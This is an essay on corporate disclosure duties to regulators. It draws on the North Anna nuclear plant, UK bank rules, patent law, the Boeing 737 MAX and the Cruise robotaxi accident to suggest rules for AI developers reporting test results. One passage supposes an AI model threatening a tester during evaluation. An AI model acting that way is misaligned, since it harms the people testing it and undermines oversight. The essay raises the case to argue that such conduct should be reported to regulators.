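Some of the charges against VEPCO concerned silence. The company had twice failed to present evidence of suspected faulting at licensing hearings, and it had not handed over reports by its own geology consultants. The NRC held that silence about an issue of major importance to a licensing decision can be a material false statement, because the purpose of the law is to give the agency full and true information. That reading is much broader than the Supreme Court's reading of "false" in Thompson's case, and a court might not accept it today, particularly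 if someone could go to prison. But VEPCO faced only a civil fine, and the Fourth Circuit thought a reading this strict on companies suited a law meant to protect public health and safety.

The NRC also held that a statement can be false even if the company doesn't know it is. The licensing board had reasoned in 1975 that punishment can't deter an innocent mistake, but it can push a company to try harder to find out what its own people know. For the same reason, the board treated VEPCO as knowing what its engineer knew. Otherwise a company could escape responsibility whenever an employee or contractor failed to pass on bad news. Intent still affects the punishment, as the NRC's *Practice and Procedure Digest* (2000) explains, and a company remains responsible for an application that a consultant helped to write.

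Expert opinions are treated more leniently. The NRC cleared VEPCO on two charges about a consultant's opinion, and the Fourth Circuit agreed because the consultant had sincerely held that opinion and had not been negligent in his investigations. The court added that a company could not protect a false statement by presenting it as an opinion. An AI developer that wrote "we judge this model to be safe" could expect similar treatment. The authority would have to show that the developer didn't believe the statement or had not done the work to support it.

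Finally, the NRC ruled that information is material if a reasonable member of its staff should consider it in doing his job. As in the Homeland Security agent's case, the information has to be capable of influencing the decision but need not have actually influenced it. However, the NRC has also held that information does not become material just because somebody discussed whether it might be.

All three rulings would count against the developer of the hypothetical model that solved 18 tasks out of 100. Leaving out the run that scored 31% could be a false statement. The developer could not excuse the omission by showing that the report's author didn't know about the run, since the engineers who ran it did. A reasonable official would surely take into account a score above the developer's own 20% limit. The literal-truth defence would help little, since omitting the run would itself be a violation.

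### A small fine and a dropped prosecution

The $60,000 fine was tiny for a company that had already invested about $600 million in the site. The Coalition had asked for $705,000. Environmental Law Reporter noted that the fine was still twelve times the largest total fine until then, but it wanted the board to suspend the licence temporarily. The board had refused because the fault was inactive, the public would need the electricity, and it had found no deliberate plan to break the law. The journal thought the obvious reason for the refusal was the money already spent. VEPCO had announced that it would pass the fine on to its customers, but the board forbade this.

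Prosecutors judged the company more harshly. After an earthquake near the plant in 2011, the Project On Government Oversight published a Justice Department memo from May 1977. According to the memo, VEPCO's president told his staff in 1973 to inform the regulator of the fault by telephone to keep the news from leaking to the public, and the company decided against a voluntary statement because it feared losing a construction permit. The Fourth Circuit refused to consider the memo, which had not been before the NRC. The memo's most damaging passages concern the spring and summer of 1973, so they don't contradict the finding that VEPCO believed what it had said in earlier years.

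The Justice Department still decided not to prosecute, largely because the regulator's own staff had known about the fault and let construction continue. The project director for North Anna and two government geologists confirmed the fault in June 1973, and the news soon reached the head of reactor regulation. He left it to others to decide how and when to tell the licensing board. In court, VEPCO could have called much of the regulatory staff to testify about this. The NRC later testified to a Senate subcommittee about its efforts to get information from staff to licensing boards sooner.

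These officials had the expertise to understand the disclosure, but they did not pass it to the board responsible for the licence in time. An AI authority could make the same mistake if its specialists read a developer's report but the officials who decide what to do about the model see only a summary.

### The rule that followed

The 1976 decision gave the NRC a strong disclosure duty to enforce, but a breach was called a "material false statement," which most people hear as an accusation of lying. Over the next decade the agency brought that charge against companies for innocent errors as well as deliberate ones. In Chilk's *Staff Requirements* (1987), a memo approving a new rule, the NRC explained that fear of the label might stop people from providing information. The agency would keep the label for the worst cases and punish the rest as ordinary violations.

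The NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* rule, 10 CFR 50.9(a), requires any information a company gives the agency, and any records the agency requires it to keep, to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". Under a similar rule for AI, if the law required a developer to keep a log of test runs, that log would have to meet the same standard as the report based on it.

Under the duty to volunteer information in paragraph (b), a company must notify the NRC of information that it has identified as having a significant implication for public health and safety or for national security. FindLaw's *Completeness and accuracy of information* gives the deadline as two working days after the company identifies it. The duty covers information that other reporting rules don't already require.

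Companies objected that the word "significant" was vague and that cautious managers would flood the NRC with paperwork. The agency replied that a company had to report only what it had itself recognised as significant, so it did not have to guess what officials would find material. Officials could look for objective signs of that recognition.

That answer made the duty clearer but weaker. VEPCO's engineer heard the professor's warning in 1970 and did not see why it mattered, so VEPCO could argue under paragraph (b) that it had never identified the information as significant and had no duty to volunteer it. That argument would be harder to make by late April 1973, when VEPCO was studying the fault, because companies don't usually study things they consider trivial. Paragraph (a) would also prohibit VEPCO's statement that no one knew of or suspected any faulting. The 1987 rule is therefore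 stricter about a false reassurance than about a failure to understand a warning.

Under the enforcement policy that came with the rule, a company that promptly corrects an error before the NRC relies on it or asks about it will generally face no enforcement action. Penalties are more serious if the correct information would probably have changed the agency's position, and somewhat lighter if it would have led to a further inspection or a formal request for information. A reviewer's follow-up question does not in itself mean that the company broke the rule, so officials can ask for clarification without seeming to accuse anyone.

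The 1987 rule did not address non-licensees such as vendors and other contractors, as the NRC acknowledged in *Requirement To Submit Complete and Accurate Information* when it considered a petition to include them. The agency eventually dropped the idea. The petitioner, Lieberman, told RadWaste Monitor that companies submitting reports for approval now had a moral incentive to be complete and accurate but no legal one. AI regulation could have a similar gap when a developer forwards an outside testing firm's results to the authority. The developer would answer for the accuracy of what it forwarded, but the firm might have no duty to mention a test that the developer had asked it to leave out.

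### What a bank's regulator would expect to hear

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises banks and other financial firms under broad principles. Principle 11 requires a firm to be open and cooperative with its regulators and to disclose anything about itself of which the FCA "would reasonably expect notice". The duty extends to a firm's unregulated activities and takes account of other companies in its group, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulatory notifications*. The FCA's *PRIN Sch 2 Notification requirements*, a table of what firms must report, sets no fixed deadline for Principle 11 and lists the time allowed as "Appropriate".

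In its *Final Notice* (2019), the FCA fined Bank of Scotland £45.5 million for breaking this principle, reduced from £65 million because the bank settled early. In the first half of 2007, the bank found misconduct in a Reading team that handled troubled business loans, and it knew large losses would follow. It did not share everything it knew with the regulator until July 2009, FIN reported. The delay held up investigations by the regulator and the police. Mark Steward, the FCA's head of enforcement, said there was no evidence that anyone at the bank had properly considered the matter, according to Financial Planning Today's *FCA fines Bank of Scotland £45m over fraud failings*.

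If he was right, nobody at the bank had decided to deceive the regulator. Under the American rule of 1987, the bank might have tried to argue that it had never identified its suspicions as something to report. Principle 11 makes that excuse weaker because the duty to disclose depends on what the regulator would reasonably expect to be told, regardless of what the bank thought.

Senior managers personally have a similar duty. In 2026 the FCA decided to fine Carlos Fuenmayor, the chief executive of BancTrust, £99,600 for failing to disclose three matters, as Saunders explained in *FCA decides to fine Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor £99,600 for disclosure failings*. The FCA considered his omissions negligent rather than deliberate. Personal liability gives at least one person in the company a reason to ask whether the regulator has been told.

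The British test works well where both sides know roughly what the regulator expects to be told. Banks have had decades to learn that their regulator expects to hear about suspected fraud. A new AI authority has no such history, so a developer could plausibly say it didn't know officials would expect a report on an abandoned experiment. The authority can reduce this problem by publishing examples of what it expects developers to report, such as any test result that crosses a limit the developer has set for itself.

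### Patent applicants and the buried document

American patent law shows what can happen when the penalty for saying too little is severe. An inventor applying for a patent and the lawyer handling the application must disclose to the Patent and Trademark Office any information they know to be material to whether the invention deserves a patent. This is usually earlier patents and articles describing something similar. Examiners do their own searches, but they have limited time and may know the field less well than the applicant.

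If a court finds that an applicant deliberately withheld such a document, it can make the whole patent unenforceable. For a valuable drug or device, that could cost far more than any fine in the North Anna case. Companies accused of infringement therefore had a strong reason to search the applicant's files for anything he had failed to mention.

Applicants responded by disclosing too much. In *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson* (2011), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, complained that lawyers were giving examiners too many documents of marginal value. The US government had told the court of one applicant who submitted 900 references without indicating which were most relevant. Fear of punishment was probably not the only cause, since a patent is also harder to challenge with a document the examiner has already seen.

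Courts have disagreed about whether an applicant can breach the duty by disclosing a key document among many others. In *Penn Yan Boats v. Sea Lark Boats* (1972), a federal court in Florida condemned an applicant for hiding the most relevant earlier patent in a long list. The Federal Circuit wrote in *Molins v. Textron* (1995) that burying a document in this way can be evidence of bad faith. But in *Fiskars v. Hunt Manufacturing* (2000), it held that an applicant who has cited a document to the examiner cannot be guilty of withholding it. The later view is easier to apply because a judge only needs to check the list, but it also protects an applicant who buries the one important document among 899 irrelevant ones.

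In *Therasense*, the court tried to reduce excessive submissions by making the penalty harder to impose. A challenger must now prove that the applicant specifically intended to deceive the Office. For an omission, the challenger must normally also prove that the Office would have refused the patent claim if it had known. That second requirement is much stricter than the North Anna test, under which information need only be capable of influencing the decision. This gives applicants less reason to submit everything, but it also lets some withhold documents that an examiner would have wanted to read.

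The Office has tried simpler remedies. In its manual for examiners, it asks applicants to leave out marginal documents and to highlight the most significant ones in a long list. In January 2025 it began charging extra for long lists, from $200 for more than 50 items to $800 for more than 200. These fees won't deter a company with a valuable invention, but they may make a lawyer hesitate to copy in every reference from an earlier application.

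### If the agency has no expert

The NRC's materiality test assumes a reader who knows the subject. NRC staff reviewing a reactor site could be expected to know why a geological fault matters. Suppose the developer of the model that scored 18 in 100 cut off each attempt after ten minutes, although many of the tasks take an hour. An expert would see that the score might be far too low. A reasonable official in a general-purpose ministry might read the same fact and not realize that it matters, so the developer could argue that it was not material to such an official.

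The developer might lose, because the test covers what a staff member *should* consider as well as what she would. Legislators could remove the doubt by defining information as material if a competent specialist in testing AI models would consider it, whether or not the authority employs one. That would protect a weak agency on paper, since a developer could not use its officials' ignorance as a defence.

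An expert standard can also leave out information that non-experts would want. The North Anna Coalition appealed against the licensing board's use of an expert standard. It wanted the board to ask what an ordinary reasonable citizen would consider, presumably because it expected this to require more disclosure. A geologist may see an old, inactive fault as routine, while a family living beside the plant would want to hear about it. Likewise, an engineer might dismiss an AI model's threat to a tester as a quirk of the test, while an official might reasonably want to know about it. A law could require disclosure of anything that either an expert or a layperson would consider important.

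Even a well-written disclosure test has no effect until someone discovers that information is missing. The Justice Department memo that POGO published credited June Allen, the Coalition's chair, and her group with forcing the NRC to act, and called it entirely likely that the agency would otherwise have imposed no penalties. The evidence at North Anna was also in a hole in the ground, where a visiting professor could see it. The evidence from an AI test run is on the developer's servers, so the nearest equivalent to the professor is an employee willing to speak or an outside tester with access.

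An agency without its own experts can rely partly on the developer's. The NRC's 1987 rule does this by basing the duty to report on what the company itself recognised as significant, which officials can sometimes establish from emails, meeting notes or a decision to run more tests. They don't need to understand the ten-minute limit to see that three engineers argued about it for a week. But employees may learn not to write such things down. Under the 1976 approach, managers have less to gain from ignoring a possible problem, because the company is responsible for what its staff knew even if they missed its importance.

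A duty to disclose does not make a long report easier to read. Applicants have overwhelmed even specialist patent examiners with documents, so an official with less training and as much to read needs more help. The authority could require each developer to list the five facts in its report most likely to change an official's mind, and have a named senior engineer sign the list. If the list omitted the ten-minute limit and the report mentioned it only on page 300, the developer would have to explain why its engineer had left it out.

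## The Boeing 737 MAX: a safety system described in scattered documents

A short list of the most important facts might have changed how American regulators judged the Boeing 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the plane in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor sent false readings to flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down as the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had told the FAA that MCAS existed, and the dispute since then has been over whether the company told the right people enough about it.

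### What MCAS did and how it grew

The MAX was an update of a plane first certified in 1967. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the old design sat so low to the ground that Boeing had to mount the new, larger engines further forward and higher. This changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack, when the wings meet the oncoming air at a steep angle. In one sharp turn that test pilots must fly for certification, the control column went slack when it should have resisted smoothly. MCAS corrected this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down without any command from the pilots.

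The first version worked only at high speed, in conditions that airline flights seldom meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the plane also handled badly at low speed when it was close to stalling (losing lift). In March 2016 Boeing approved a new version that worked at low speed too and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees.

The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight, so one faulty sensor could set it off. It could also start again after the pilots had corrected it. The MCAS that Boeing had built for a US Air Force tanker had more safeguards. It used data from at least two sensors and made one movement per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the stick.

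On the MAX, Boeing relied on the pilots to deal with a false activation of MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing assumed pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, or a little over one degree in four seconds. The first version would have reached its limit in just over two seconds, but the new one could run for more than nine, so Boeing was now counting on pilots to interrupt the movement partway. The reviewers found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind the four-second figure.

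### Who at the FAA knew what

Several parts of the FAA had to evaluate the plane. Certification engineers decided whether the design met the safety rules, and flight-test staff flew it. The Aircraft Evaluation Group (AEG) assessed how much training airline pilots would need. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to qualify for the MAX after something like a lecture or a computer course, without simulator training.

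In 2013 some Boeing employees worried about emphasising that MCAS was a new function. If they did, one of them wrote, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They planned to keep using the name MCAS internally but describe the software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moved the stabiliser.

The House committee accepted that this description was technically accurate, but an official who hears about an addition to a familiar system has little reason to ask more. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that because Boeing presented MCAS as a modification of Speed Trim, the FAA had not looked at it more closely. Boeing told the committee that its employees had repeatedly named MCAS to regulators and called it "new". The committee agreed that Boeing had done so in some of the information it gave the FAA.

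On the morning of 30 March 2016, the programme's leaders approved the more powerful version of MCAS. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, emailed the AEG to ask whether Boeing could remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. Boeing argued that the software operated only far outside normal flight. The AEG official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it at the time. In January 2017 he also asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the table of differences between the old and new planes.

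Other FAA staff did learn of the redesign. Boeing had planned for FAA pilots to try it in a simulator and in the air that summer, and later said FAA staff had watched it work during certification flights. The inspector general confirmed in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change. But certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not, Courthouse News reported.

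Boeing employees did much of the review on the FAA's behalf. American law allows the agency to delegate certification work to qualified employees of the manufacturer, who are supposed to act in the FAA's interest while the manufacturer pays them. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans. It had kept two safety assessments relevant to MCAS, but it delegated approval of one to Boeing that December. In January 2017, it rejected a draft of the other because of errors and, at the same time, delegated approval of the corrected version. The FAA's certification engineers did not review MCAS in detail until after the Indonesian crash. Some of them were then seeing "a full picture of how MCAS worked" for the first time, according to the inspector general's report, as quoted in Insurance Journal (2020).

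Staffing made delegation hard to avoid. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted about 1,500 people in Boeing's certification unit and 45 in the FAA office that oversaw it. Twenty-four of the 45 were engineers, and they covered five families of aircraft. The reviewers objected that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks on it were good enough. They did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities practise.

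The FAA also delegated some of its work to Boeing employees. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four of the employees authorised to act for the FAA had prepared, reviewed, approved or received these documents. The House committee found no sign that any of them told the agency, and no rule specifically required them to.

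At North Anna, the nuclear regulators treated the company as knowing what its engineer knew. By the same logic, Boeing might have argued that the FAA knew whatever its authorised representatives knew. Accepting that argument would defeat the purpose of disclosure, because these representatives were Boeing employees and telling them would not inform the FAA's own staff.

### Why nobody could put the facts together

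Because the MAX was an updated 737, many of the documents Boeing submitted were revisions of the previous model's. MCAS affected several systems, so its description was spread across several documents. The technical review concluded that even staff who had read the files would not have learned key details such as which signals MCAS used and how far it could move the stabiliser.

Some of the documents were also out of date. Boeing had not updated its certification plans or a preliminary safety assessment to describe MCAS at low speed. Its safety analysis covered Revision C of the software requirements, but Boeing added the low-speed function in Revision D, and the FAA certified the plane with Revision E. Boeing had decided that no new analysis was necessary because it considered high speed the critical case.

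The FAA also received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, which set out what could go wrong and how serious it would be. The assumptions behind the analysis, some of them important, stayed in Boeing's internal documents, and the summary arrived too late for the FAA to influence the design.

| Fact about MCAS | What the FAA had |
|---|---|
| It existed and moved the stabiliser | Boeing had told several offices |
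| It took its data from one sensor at a time | At best, scattered pieces that did not make this plain |
| It worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees | Flight-test staff knew of the redesign, but key certification documents still described the earlier version |
| Boeing had made important assumptions in its hazard analysis | A summary without the details |
| A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react | No record that Boeing sent this |

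Scattered documents therefore explain only part of the failure. A patient engineer might have pieced together how MCAS used its sensors, but she could not have learned about the ten-second reaction, which was in documents Boeing never sent, or the redesign, which came after the safety assessment was written. Putting everything in one well-indexed file would have made the documentation easier to follow but would not have fixed these omissions.

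The AEG's staff were in the weakest position. According to the technical review, they probably did not know how much the design had changed, so they did not realize their information was insufficient. The official with the 18-in-100 report has the same problem when she doesn't know that a model's access to tools matters. The House committee found that even Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly when he approved its design, so a regulator outside the company could hardly have been expected to know more.

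The reviewers believed that better-informed FAA engineers would probably have required an "issue paper", a document that the agency and a manufacturer use to settle unusual technical questions. The FAA wrote 88 of these for the MAX, but none specifically on MCAS. The reviewers thought such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots use to raise the nose. They were judging with hindsight, though, and the flight-test staff who knew about the redesign had not prevented the plane's approval.

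The review recommended that the FAA refuse any description of a function that is split among several documents. It allowed that a safety analysis may need more than one document, provided they are well organised and follow the function as a whole. It also recommended that manufacturers list every proposed change to an aircraft, however trivial. That would make it harder to leave out something like MCAS, but the list could easily be so long that nobody notices it. The review itself criticised certification for concentrating on so many small details that people could lose sight of the whole plane.

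Following the rules did not guarantee an adequate disclosure. A draft FAA review of Boeing's MCAS documents, written after the first crash, found that an independent reader could not have understood the full system from the safety assessment alone, yet it identified no violation of the FAA's requirements. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General also concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and that limitations in that process had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

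Republican leaders on the House committee read the inspector general's earlier timeline in a similar way, AJOT reported. They said the FAA had followed its process and relied on assumptions it now had to reconsider. Committee Republicans called the House report, which Democratic staff wrote, "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The two sides disagreed more about blame than about what had happened. Even if Boeing broke no documentation rule, the AEG did not know about the redesign when it agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

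### Does telling one office count as telling the regulator?

A manufacturer can reasonably say that the FAA is one agency, so if FAA pilots have flown the new version, the company has shown it to the regulator. The company does not control whom those pilots talk to afterwards. In the North Anna case, the Justice Department declined to prosecute largely because the regulator's own staff had known about the fault.

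But Forkner had asked the AEG to decide whether MCAS belonged in the pilots' manual. That depended partly on how often pilots might encounter it, which the redesign had just changed. A company that asks an office for a decision should give that office the facts the decision depends on, or at least make sure someone else has. Flight-test staff who watched MCAS work at low speed had no particular reason to think the AEG had agreed to leave it out of the manual on the assumption that it didn't work at those speeds.

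An AI developer could easily create the same confusion. Suppose it shows an authority's cybersecurity team a model using tools, while the officials deciding on the model's release have a report on tests without tools. Both groups have seen accurate information, but the officials lack what they need to make the decision. The developer could prevent this by sending every office involved the same short notice whenever the system changes. The authority could name one person to receive these notices and pass them on. The technical review suggested a related safeguard, that manufacturers keep records of their dealings with regulators. Its members could not see what Boeing had told FAA staff in briefings, so they could not judge how much those staff had learned.

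### The prosecutions of Boeing and its chief technical pilot

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the AEG (*Boeing Charged with 737 Max Fraud Conspiracy*, 2021). Prosecutors said that two of Boeing's technical pilots had learned in November 2016 that MCAS worked at low speed and had concealed this from the AEG, and that manuals and training materials lacked information about MCAS as a result. On this theory, deceiving the AEG was enough, even though other FAA staff had seen the new version. The charge also suited a case about withheld information, because conspiracy to defraud the government covers more kinds of deceit than a law such as § 1014, which requires proof of a false statement.

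Boeing settled for more than $2.5 billion. Less than a tenth of that, $243.6 million, was a criminal penalty, while $1.77 billion was for Boeing's airline customers and $500 million was for the heirs and relatives of the passengers who died, according to NewsNation's *Boeing agrees to $2.5B settlement to resolve US criminal probe*. Michigan Public's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 Billion Settlement Over Deadly 737 Max Crashes* (2021) reported that Boeing admitted misleading regulators but did not plead guilty. The government agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms. According to PubKGroup, the government did not require an independent monitor because it attributed the concealment to specific individuals and did not consider it pervasive in the company.

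Forkner was the only individual prosecutors took to trial. Their best-known evidence was a chat message he sent a colleague in November 2016, after seeing MCAS activate at low speed in a simulator. In it, he said he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. If that was true, he had not been dishonest before then, and the case depended on his failure to correct the record afterwards. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign and that FAA engineers already knew about it. In March 2022, a Texas jury quickly acquitted him of wire fraud.

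The verdict does not settle whether Boeing misled the AEG, because juries don't give reasons and the wire fraud charges concerned an alleged scheme to obtain money from airlines by deceiving the regulator, not deception alone. The acquittal shows how hard it can be to convict one employee when knowledge is spread across a company and its regulator. Boeing itself had admitted deception in a settlement, so no jury had tested the government's account of what the company did.

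In 2024 the government found that Boeing had violated the 2021 agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, Fortune (2024) reported. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December. In May 2025 Boeing agreed to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, including an additional $445 million for the victims' families, and the government agreed to drop the charge, according to Fortune (2025). O'Connor criticised the agreement but dismissed the case in November 2025. Neither Boeing nor Forkner was convicted, and no trial court decided whether Boeing's disclosures to other FAA staff could have been a defence to the charge that it deceived the AEG.

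### The disclosure law of 2020

Congress had already changed the rules for future planes. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, requires makers of large airliners to give the FAA "safety critical information" even when the agency has delegated the certification work. The law says what this must include:

- how any system works, and how it can fail, if it controls a safety-critical function or changes the plane's flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew;
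- similar details of the autopilot and the automatic throttle;
- any failure or operating condition that the manufacturer expects to have hazardous or catastrophic results;
- any handling problem that would break the rules if software did not correct it;
- a safety assessment of these automatic systems and of any other part whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

MCAS would fall under several of these headings because it moved the stabiliser without a command from the pilots, and Boeing had added it to make the plane's handling acceptable. Calling it an addition to Speed Trim would make no difference, because the law defines the information by what a system does, not by whether the manufacturer considers it new.

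The new law would probably also require Boeing to disclose the danger of a ten-second reaction. In internal documents, Boeing rated a false activation as hazardous even if pilots reacted in about four seconds, and as catastrophic if they took more than ten. Either conclusion would trigger the duty to disclose. But this part of the law depends on what the manufacturer expects or has concluded, so a company that never studied slow reactions might have nothing to report under it. The first heading is harder to avoid because it applies whether or not the manufacturer sees a danger.

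Manufacturers must also report new information and design changes that would materially alter what they have submitted. The FAA must check at several points during certification whether changes have made a system novel or unusual. Flight manuals must describe automatic systems like MCAS and tell pilots what to do if those systems fail. A manufacturer that knowingly breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This is far less than the 2021 settlement, but the FAA can impose it without proving a conspiracy.

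The law lets the FAA decide what form the disclosure takes, so it does not itself forbid the scattered descriptions that the technical review wanted the agency to reject. It also requires that the information be given to the head of the FAA, who cannot personally read every safety assessment. Someone in the agency still has to make sure that the people who decide what training pilots need are told about design changes.

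## Cruise: showing regulators a video without explaining it

In the worst accident at Cruise, a San Francisco robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), a driverless car ran over a woman and then dragged her about 20 feet. The dragging was the most important fact about the accident, and a single 45-second video showed it, whereas Boeing had scattered the description of its software over many documents. The day after the accident, Cruise staff spoke to five sets of officials and never brought up the dragging themselves. In most of these conversations, they played the video, or tried to, and waited for questions.

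Much of the evidence comes from an investigation that the law firm Quinn Emanuel conducted for its clients, Cruise and GM. Cruise filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses commercial passenger services in the state (Cruise, 2024). The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators.

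### The accident and what Cruise knew by morning

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman crossing the street against the light. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked but still hit her. It stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on at up to about 7 miles per hour with her underneath. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to pull out of traffic.

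Early news reports blamed Cruise and did not mention the Nissan. Within minutes of the accident, Cruise had a 14-second video that proved the reports wrong, but it ended before the dragging. Executives spent much of the night planning how to correct the story, and the press team showed journalists a slowed-down version of the video.

At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, posted in the company's emergency chat channel that the car seemed to have moved with the woman under it. The full video, which combined nine camera views, reached staff at 6:28. By about seven, more than 100 employees had heard about the dragging, including senior leaders, who decided not to update the company's public statement. The press team continued into the afternoon to tell reporters, falsely, that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting her.

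Around midday, engineers asked whether Cruise should take its cars off the road until they could better detect a person underneath. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and his chief operating officer decided that one very rare accident did not justify this. Regulators might have disagreed, but they could not weigh the question without knowing about the dragging.

### Five conversations with officials

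The first briefing was for the San Francisco mayor's transport adviser. Wood played the full video twice over a poor connection. According to Prashanthi Raman, the Cruise vice president who was with him, the adviser noticed that the car moved again but did not ask about dragging. Raman had not heard about the dragging and did not spot it in the video.

Cruise next dealt with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, which had emailed that morning to ask how the car had moved before and after the impact and whether Cruise's systems could detect that a pedestrian was trapped. While the team prepared, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team chose the full video over a shorter one because it did not want NHTSA to accuse it of "hiding the ball".

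In the meeting, the video kept freezing or going blank because of Wood's home internet connection. He also paused it at the impact to take questions and forgot to restart it. Either Wood or a NHTSA official remarked that moving the car was the last thing you would want to do with a pedestrian underneath. The remark was probably about how firefighters had freed the woman, but nobody from Cruise added that the car had moved. Two officials said the video was worth a thousand words. Afterwards a Cruise lawyer told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car started moving again, and that he expected questions once NHTSA had the complete copy. Cruise sent that copy at 1:40 p.m.

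Cruise and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, still disagree about what happened at their 11:30 meeting. The DMV said the footage ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff present said Wood played the full video, although with glitches, and some recalled officials looking away in shock. One Cruise employee agreed with the DMV, and an examination of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Wood had probably played the full video but that officials may well have been unable to see the dragging. Later evidence gives some support to the finding that Wood played the full video. When Cruise showed the DMV a different video on 13 October, an official asked where the nine-camera version was, which suggests the DMV had seen at least part of it.

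Wood and Raman also remembered him telling the DMV that the car had gone into a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a controlled safe stop. An expert might have worked out from this that the car had tried to pull over, but not that there was a woman underneath it.

Jose Alvarado of Cruise described the accident by phone to Ashlyn Kong, a CPUC analyst, using talking points that left out the car's second movement. He says he offered to show her the full video and she declined, but she says in a sworn statement that he made no such offer. Some of Cruise's internal messages from that month support his account, including one from before the dispute began. According to Alvarado, Kong mainly wanted to know whether the car had been carrying a passenger.

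Only the last briefing, for the city's transport, police and fire departments, went as Cruise says it intended. The video played without trouble. A fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and Wood replayed the video up to half a dozen times. When an official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, Cruise said yes. Two of the four Cruise employees present were also watching the full video for the first time, and one compared seeing the car move again to a "jolt of lightning".

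### The written reports

Cruise also had to report the crash to NHTSA in writing within a day, and to update the report on the tenth day and again if it learned anything material. NHTSA's *Consent Order* quotes the report form's instructions to give "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging drafted the first report. He sent it for approval to three colleagues, including the deputy general counsel, who that morning had called the second movement the biggest issue. The reviewers softened the wording to say that the Nissan "deflected" the woman in front of the Cruise car instead of "launching" her. Nobody discussed adding the dragging. Cruise filed the report at 2:37 p.m., about an hour after it had sent NHTSA the full video.

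The ten-day report repeated the same account and said there were no updates. The paralegal had asked colleagues for any news, in particular about the woman's condition. One of them replied that there was none, meaning about her condition, but the paralegal understood that there was no news at all. No lawyer appears to have checked the report before the paralegal filed it.

Cruise first described the dragging in a report of 3 November, after GM pressed the company to include it. Cruise added a sentence saying that the car had tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward". One of Cruise's lawyers had thought the addition unnecessary because a separate recall notice would cover the same facts.

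Some employees told Quinn Emanuel they had thought the reports only needed to give notice of a crash, not describe what followed. That is hard to reconcile with the form's request for post-crash details. In its written answer to the CPUC on 19 October, Cruise went a little further than in its early NHTSA reports. It said the car had tried to reach a minimal risk condition by pulling out of its lane, but not that it had dragged the woman along. This was true, but a reader who had not watched the attached video would have pictured a sensible safety manoeuvre.

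### Did Cruise mean to deceive anyone?

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence it reviewed did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to officials. Staff had planned to let the "video speak for itself", an approach the firm called fundamentally flawed. Different teams attended different briefings, and some of the people speaking for Cruise did not yet know about the dragging. The "us versus them" attitude is clear in the notes staff prepared when NHTSA decided to open an investigation. They planned to tell the agency that such investigations were punitive and to question its motives.

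The firm's best argument is that Cruise would have had little reason to hide from the DMV what it sent to NHTSA the same afternoon and showed to the San Francisco police. This makes it very unlikely that Cruise planned to conceal the dragging permanently, but it is weaker evidence against the more ordinary temptation to hand over the whole file and hope nobody asks about the worst part. One employee recalled hearing that a colleague at the DMV meeting had said afterwards "we dodged a bullet". That account is second-hand, and relief after the meeting does not prove that there was a plan beforehand. Still, if Cruise had wanted the DMV to know about the dragging, it could have telephoned that afternoon.

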